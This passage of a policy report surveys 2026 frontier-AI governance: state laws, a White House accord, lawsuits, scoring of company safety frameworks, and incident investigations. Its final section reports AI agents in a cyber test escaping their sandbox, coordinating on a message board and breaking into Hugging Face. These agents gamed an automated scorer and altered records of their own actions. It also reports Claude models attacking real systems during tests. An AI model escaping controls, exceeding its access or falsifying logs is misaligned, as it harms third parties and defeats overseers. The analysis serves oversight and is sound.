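The clearest change so far is political. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. In September, Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gives officials until May 2027 to publish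 criteria for the verification organisations and sets the main deadline for the auditors in December 2027.

The same order asked for advice on going further. The resulting report appeared in November, and the governor's office summarised it in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends that the state take over setting baseline standards from the companies, and that independent bodies test models throughout training and deployment. Under its proposals, the state could order a company to shut a model down in an emergency and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. One of the four expert advisers was Gillian Hadfield, who with Jack Clark had proposed licensed private regulators in 2023.

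None of these recommendations is law. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills lawmakers have drafted (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). The decision on those bills will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to write independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

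### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Policymakers face what the report calls an evidence dilemma, much like the Collingridge dilemma. If they regulate early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims.

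California currently relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. A company reporting an incident must state when it happened, why it is reportable and whether the company was using the model internally, and include a "short and plain" description. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Officials also can't pass the report to other developers whose models may have the same fault. Warnings about a faulty valve similarly failed to reach reactor operators before the Three Mile Island accident.

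The summaries of internal risks have a different weakness. A company must send whatever assessments it makes, but it decides how thorough they are, so it will have less to report if it looks less carefully.

Singer and colleagues admit that the law is not enough and that California will also have to build up the organisations that can evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement. The first two are most of what "verify" means. Singer and colleagues also treat some basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones.

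Several contributors to this work have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project and co-author of the proposal to regulate companies rather than models, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the writers, has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. They finished their contributions before moving, and a call for better incident reporting is unlikely to favour AI companies. But the moves show how few experts there are, and a regulator that needs to check a company's claims will often compete with that company to hire them.

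John Bailey reaches a similar view from a free-market perspective in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws. He says all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The federal government

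Congress has passed no frontier AI law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from opposite parties, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create federal transparency and audit requirements. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would also stop states from regulating model development for three years, though they could still apply their consumer protection and product liability laws. The same month, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's first element as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the states' laws into national ones.

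These proposals stalled, largely over what would happen to state law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that Congress should override state laws only narrowly, and only after passing strong federal rules. It also recommends that the government itself check the companies at first, because there is no market of independent private assessors yet.

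On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is a promise to the White House rather than a law. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the accord has four layers: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, and have an independent committee of the board review progress.

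The signatories face no penalty for breaking any of these commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was only a start.

The accord's content is better than its enforcement. It covers who has authority inside a company and who checks them, which the state laws mostly do not, so it is the nearest thing to a national policy on how AI companies should be organised. It also resembles the early years of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, when members did not clean up faster than other firms.

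Cato and Brookings disagree about how much this matters. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Wheeler, writing for Brookings just before the accord, wants some assurance that AI companies decide in the public interest and does not expect self-regulation to provide it. Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution, and the accord may likewise work better for some risks than for others. A company has its own reasons to stop its agents from hacking other firms, but less reason to give up a profitable model because of a small chance of disaster for everyone else.

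### The lawsuits

While legislators argue, lawyers have started using older laws. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco's Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow claim that the breach violated a California computer-fraud statute, and that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own, Duball reports.

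Intent is the difficulty, because anti-hacking laws usually target someone who knowingly enters a computer without permission, and OpenAI did not want its agents to do this. The Institute for Law & AI sees a plausible case under the equivalent federal statute, but says courts would have to settle hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. It wants Congress to extend the statute to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins. If the plaintiffs win, developers would pay for the kind of smaller accident that Weil hopes will come before a catastrophe.

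On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a far more ambitious suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity. Unlike the class action, which concerns a break-in that happened, this suit asks a court to prevent harm that has not occurred. The companies will presumably reply that California's legislature considered frontier AI and chose to require disclosure rather than ban development.

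Lawsuits can change how companies behave before any plaintiff wins. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A finance director could treat that warning as a reason to spend more on safety, but it may equally be standard legal caution. No company is yet known to have delayed a release because of a lawsuit.

### Too weak or too early

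The text of a law is good evidence of what companies may lawfully do, but much worse evidence of what they will do. Anyone who read SB 53 closely in 2025 could have seen that it did not require companies to report a harmless escape. But companies may exceed their duties, as OpenAI did by disclosing the breach, or meet them only formally.

A year of practice adds little to this. SB 53 took effect for every large developer on the same day, so there is no comparable group outside the law. There have been few incidents, the reports are confidential, and the models, public opinion and the competition all changed in the same months. If companies became more careful in 2026, the law may have been the reason, but so may the shock of seeing agents break into other companies. Researchers will have better evidence when Illinois's audits begin, if they can compare the auditors' findings with what the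 companies had already told California.

People who think the laws are too weak can make a strong case from the text. Companies write and interpret their own standards, the American fines are small, and no American official can use these laws to stop a release. The incident rule missed the first widely known case of the kind of event it was meant for. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the danger.

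People who fear premature rules can cite the same failure. California's legislators had expert advice and still defined a reportable incident so badly that the definition needed rewriting within a year. If they had written detailed safety tests instead, those would probably be out of date too, and companies would be spending their safety budgets on passing them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) makes a similar point about the definition of a frontier model, which burdens fairly harmless models if it is too broad and misses dangerous ones if it is too narrow. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.

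How long a mistake in a law lasts depends on who can correct it. California passed two further laws within a year of SB 53 and is drafting more, so its mistakes have not become permanent so far. The EU has kept a definition of "serious incident" that does not suit general-purpose models, and the Commission has had to work around it with guidelines. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. It also proposes requiring companies to report events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its controls, whether or not they lead to harm.

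The case against regulating too early is strongest for detailed technical standards. A duty to report a model's escape, or a power to investigate one, does not depend on which tests are in current use, and a badly drafted reporting duty at worst creates needless paperwork. A power to shut down a model is riskier because an official could misuse it, but it would not go out of date as a list of approved tests would. The effects of delay can also be hard to reverse. If Congress barred the states from regulating model development for three years and then wrote weak rules of its own, nobody could correct them until Congress acted again.

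## Audits of company safety frameworks and promises

Lawmakers in California and the EU let AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks now has legal consequences. Researchers have scored the frameworks, tracked how companies revised them, and checked whether companies kept earlier promises. Most of the researchers' evidence is what companies publish, which may differ a good deal from what companies do.

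### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework gets 0% for any practice it omits, and firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider".

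Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The standard is demanding. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on a criterion that asks them to state the risk they will accept as a probability and an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. It may be fairer to compare companies with what their rivals have already promised. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

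The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where a company following best practice would score 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis the figures are 39% and 17%. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear plants now, while good methods of analysing frontier AI risk may not exist yet. Most companies have not promised these organisational measures, although they are among the easiest to adopt if the researchers are right. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for the risk process. No company promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

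However, some of the best provisions came from companies well behind the frontier, and a strict promise places little burden on a company whose models are too weak to trigger it.

### How Anthropic got 34%

Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for reducing them and 49% for governance, an average of 34%. The governance score is a weighted average.

| Part of governance | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points contributed |
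|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 11.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% | 7.8 |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Oversight by the board and others | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 48.7 |

Anthropic's 63% for culture is the average of its scores on three criteria. It got 50% for its leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, and 50% for risk culture because it has compulsory training in information security. It got 90% for encouraging staff to speak up because it promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation.

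Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total. A zero for culture would have lowered Anthropic's overall score by only 1.6 points, so the overall ranking barely reflects culture.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on the middle criterion for risk culture, which covers things like training and safety drills. The researchers conclude from this that companies neglect risk culture, but only Meta, Naver and Cohere scored that low for culture as a whole. All of these scores measure how much a company wrote about culture. NVIDIA got the top score for risk culture, 75%, partly for saying that it runs regular safety drills, though the researchers did not check whether the drills took place.

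### Who can overrule the safety advice

OpenAI scored 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff that recommends safeguards. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) assessed the same framework much less favorably in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They classified its provisions by how strongly each one calls for an action, from allowing it to demanding it, and concluded that the framework does not demand any action.

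Their best evidence is the chief executive's power over the group. He, or someone he designates, appoints its members and decides what resources the work gets. He can reject the group's recommendations or decide without consulting it, and the framework says the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review his decisions and the board can reverse them, but the framework doesn't say when they must. OpenAI deserves credit for having the committee, but the committee can't stop a release. SaferAI's researchers noticed this too, and gave OpenAI only 50% on a separate criterion about challenging management.

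Coggins and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. They object that OpenAI prioritizes evaluating risks in only 3 of 24 categories, but the 24 include environmental harm and discrimination, and OpenAI tests for some of the others outside this framework. They also argue that the framework encourages the release of models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm, because OpenAI deleted that rating from the 2025 version. But OpenAI said the rating had played no part in its operations, and it had already released a model rated "medium" for biological and chemical risks, so the deletion mostly made the document match existing practice.

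They also say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board's safety committee, citing a May 2024 announcement, but he left the committee that September. Their last objection is that the framework is only a PDF file, but that would mean no company policy could require anything. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a chief executive who overrules his advisers does not break a framework that allows him to.

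The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but if every company followed such a rule, the least careful one would set the baseline for the others' safeguards.

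### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

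OpenAI met 25 of the 30 (83%), Apple met 4 (13%), and the average was 53%. Apple signed a year after the first group, so it had only about five months to show results.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images. Those points count towards the overall average. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each published enough to score 67%, so a company can describe some of its security without helping thieves.

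The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To pass on this promise, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, even though OpenAI had the highest overall score.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it without publishing evidence, since only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. A pass is also limited evidence. The researchers ignored news reports and leaks, and they gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, passed on protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

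It is also unclear whether the promises changed anything, since companies might have done the same things without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report within six months what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Grading conduct as well as documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven experts used evidence available by 3 June 2026 to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety research, incident handling and treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

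xAI shows how far a document can differ from conduct. In SaferAI's study it came second for culture with 58%, helped by a promise to protect whistleblowers. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and gave it an F for governance. xAI had also promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them. At Meta, the institute considered the whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

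The index has its own weaknesses. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how the panel reached a C+. The indicators include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company could lose marks merely for disagreeing with the institute.

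The panel's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

Within months, however, OpenAI did pause: in August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some training. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A company can therefore do more than its written pledges suggest. But these short pauses set a company back much less than the open-ended one it might need if it could not make a model safe.

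### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised their frameworks

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised dedicated work on finding new kinds of risk. SaferAI's researchers found no such promise in the April 2025 version. That version also dropped persuasion from the abilities that OpenAI tracks most closely, although OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion a few months earlier.

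In August 2026, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). By November it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. In July, the Future of Life Institute's report card had urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely. The break-in is a more likely reason for the change than the institute's recommendation.

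Anthropic had promised a set of precautions called ASL-3 for models that could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. In May 2025, one week before it released Claude Opus 4, which needed those precautions, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security had to withstand. The change was much criticised, and SaferAI's researchers lowered Anthropic's score because the company had not adequately justified the change.

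In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, but this time it explained the change at length. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. The worry is reasonable, because staff who know that a certain finding will halt the company have a motive not to reach it. But the promise was meant for situations in which stopping would hurt, and Anthropic can now continue in those situations without breaking its word. The pause mechanism it called for in June would also bind its rivals.

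Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if AI has made progress much faster or if the company expects it to, and Anthropic said it was relying on expectation. Five days earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

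### Whether evidence or competition drives the changes

Barkett and colleagues distinguish drift from learning by whether changes follow competitors' moves or safety evidence. By that test, the two most recent changes look like learning. OpenAI tightened its rules after a serious incident, and Anthropic declared its threshold met after seeing data on its own progress, although Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid misleading investors.

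The earlier changes look worse. One was Anthropic's change before the Opus 4 release. Another was at xAI, whose draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without those limits. xAI also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some emergencies, saying instead that it "may" do so.

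Some revisions loosen parts of a framework and tighten others. In September 2025 Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the pace as an example, while the new one used the vaguer phrase "substantially accelerating". The company also stopped naming the three internal councils that oversee the framework. But the new version covered harmful manipulation and gave more attention to misaligned models. A count of stricter and looser clauses would depend on how the person counting weighed each one.

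Dates alone can't show whether a company revised its safety framework to suit a release, because frontier companies release models so often. If a company makes a major release every 110 days, a revision made at a random time has a 6% chance (7/110) of falling in the week before a release. The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 revision is therefore suspicious, though a company may also finalise its rules just before it first needs them.

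Competitors' releases are much less informative. If four rivals each release a major model every 110 days, the chance that at least one of them did so in the previous 30 days is 1 − (1 − 30/110)^4, or about 72%. Most revisions would therefore follow a competitor's release within 30 days by chance alone.

The public record therefore shows fairly well what changed and when, but rarely why. SaferAI's researchers recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, as Anthropic in effect did in February. A published reason may still not be the real one, and checking it would require seeing the company's drafts, test results and internal discussions.

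### An auditor inside the company

An internal auditor could audit a company's safety framework and promises. She works for the company but reports to its board, so the managers she examines do not control her report. Internal audit is standard in listed companies and banks. In SaferAI's study, 7 of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft's had the highest score, at 50%.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three things such an auditor might examine:

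- **The model.** The auditor checks whether capability evaluations reflect real behaviour and whether filters work. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts, can delay a release, and goes out of date fastest.
- **The systems around it.** The auditor checks access controls, logs and incident response. These change more slowly, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the necessary skills.
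- **Governance.** The auditor checks who can approve a release, who can overrule them, and whether warnings reach the people in charge. This is the cheapest kind of audit, and its findings last longest.

At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could find out how often the chief executive had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice and whether the board looked at each case, which nobody can learn from the framework.

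An audit of governance can still be too narrow. Anthropic's 2025 framework promised an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Annual audits may also be too infrequent. A company with a major release every 110 days would put out about three models between audits, so Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different things at different intervals.

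Employees who audit their own company can see secret material with less risk of a leak, while an outside firm is more independent. A company could combine the two by employing a chief auditor who brings in specialists and limits what each of them sees.

Gomez and colleagues propose a design but give no evidence that it makes AI companies safer. The auditors in Gujarat lied for clients who chose and paid them, and an internal auditor is even more dependent, because one company pays her whole salary. Her independence depends on the board's, and a board that wants a fast release can ignore her. The public would not normally see her report. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to have the results reported to the board or its equivalent, but it lets them decide who does the checking.

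### Problems that a better document would not solve

Companies could fix some of these gaps by adopting a rival's written commitment and following it, but others need research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the open problems by cause. In some cases, scientists do not agree on what works. In others, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management. In the rest, people agree on what to do, but companies have not done it properly. Regulators can require companies to adopt agreed practices, but regulation cannot resolve scientific disagreement.

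Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, review risk management in five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing them. Planning is already difficult because, as Dobbe objects, the developer of a general-purpose model can't say in advance everything it will be used for. What the model can do depends on how people instruct it and which tools they connect to it. The developer also has to anticipate misuse, but methods for this are immature, and Ziosi and colleagues say most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. This is partly because companies don't know all the scenarios, but they could at least list the ones they do know.

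This makes SaferAI's scores easier to interpret. A company shouldn't be blamed for a low score on risk analysis if the score reflects science that nobody has done yet, as it may, but that explanation doesn't apply to a low score on internal audit. The two studies agree, but they are not entirely independent, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both.

To keep their task manageable, Ziosi and colleagues left out governance, the area where SaferAI found the widest gap between typical and best practice. They also warn that a short list of problems in one area may only mean that few people have studied it.

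## Investigations of the 2026 incidents at AI companies

A company's safety framework shows outsiders little about what its staff do when an alarm goes off, but incident investigations can show more. The best-documented case so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide the model's ability to attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700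 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the immediate consequences limited but noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

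### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
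| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to a shared internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked the service offline | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
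| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Agents turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests |
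| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

The responders who handled the June alert knew about the message board. But OpenAI writes that on 5 July, eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the compromise as a security flaw, fixed it, and let the tests restart. This can happen without anyone hiding information, as in Vaughan's cases of "structural secrecy".

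The sighting in late May may have been the best chance to prevent the breach. The internal model behind most of the attack came from training runs that OpenAI began in May and June. OpenAI later found that during one of those runs, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data without permission, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Stopping in May might therefore have produced a different model, whereas stopping on 27 June would have ended only one test, though nobody can be sure that an earlier stop would have changed the model.

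OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which draws on a Reuters timeline.

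OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says in a blog post of the same day that they "should have". Neither document explains why the on-call staff let the run continue in June. METR's researchers, under the terms of their investigation, concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI is therefore the only source for most of what its staff knew and decided.

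### Two emails and a resignation

Some employees had complained about monitoring well before the breach. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times story, describes emails in which two of them told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

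The Times reporters saw the messages, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The complaint was also right on an important point. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, but has since admitted that it did not run them on the tests that led to the breach.

According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its security faster. Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, were responsible for many day-to-day security decisions. Brockman also helps run the business, and Barkett and colleagues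 advise having safety staff report to managers who are not responsible for release dates.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn and called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. The events of early July fit Robinson's description quite well, because OpenAI found one flaw, fixed it and continued.

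These accounts show that executives heard a relevant warning and put the schedule first, but not that the same pressure influenced the on-call staff on 27 June, who were probably different people making a much smaller decision. It is also unclear how many other warnings the executives received that spring, or how many were wrong.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

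OpenAI's agents had to defeat the controls around them, whereas Anthropic's models had an open connection that nobody meant to give them. Anthropic classed its models' behaviour as misaligned, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It reached this judgement even though the behaviour could be explained most simply by a mistake in setting up the tests, with the models doing roughly what the testers had asked.

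Claude mistook real systems for part of a test and behaved worse than it should have, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness. A developer could reduce both problems by training models to act as though their actions might have real consequences. But a model that did this consistently might refuse to attack anything in a cybersecurity test, and the developer would then learn less about its abilities.

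Some of OpenAI's agents had less excuse. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and that its task did not extend to Hugging Face. It held back until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission. Other agents refused to take part.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but OpenAI's agents did a good deal of research into altering the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations, all small. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

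### Two pauses and a stricter rule for alerts

OpenAI stopped all work with the internal model on 25 July. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI attributed these decisions to the breach and to the possibility that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the breach.

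OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so running $100 million worth of agents would cost about $20 million more. This is a large expense for a company short of computing power, and a rival that skipped it could do more research for the same money.

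OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. In the most serious cases, the system now pages safety, security and research staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule, at least on paper, puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, unlike NASA's decision to launch *Challenger*, where it fell on the engineers who wanted a delay.

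OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The new safety cases and staged reviews were also in place.

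The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. A faster switch would not have shortened the time people spent investigating, but the 30-minute rule might shorten it. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, so the whole process should take a little over an hour if everything works as planned. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of its machines. An hour would have been fast enough then, but it may not be for a later model.

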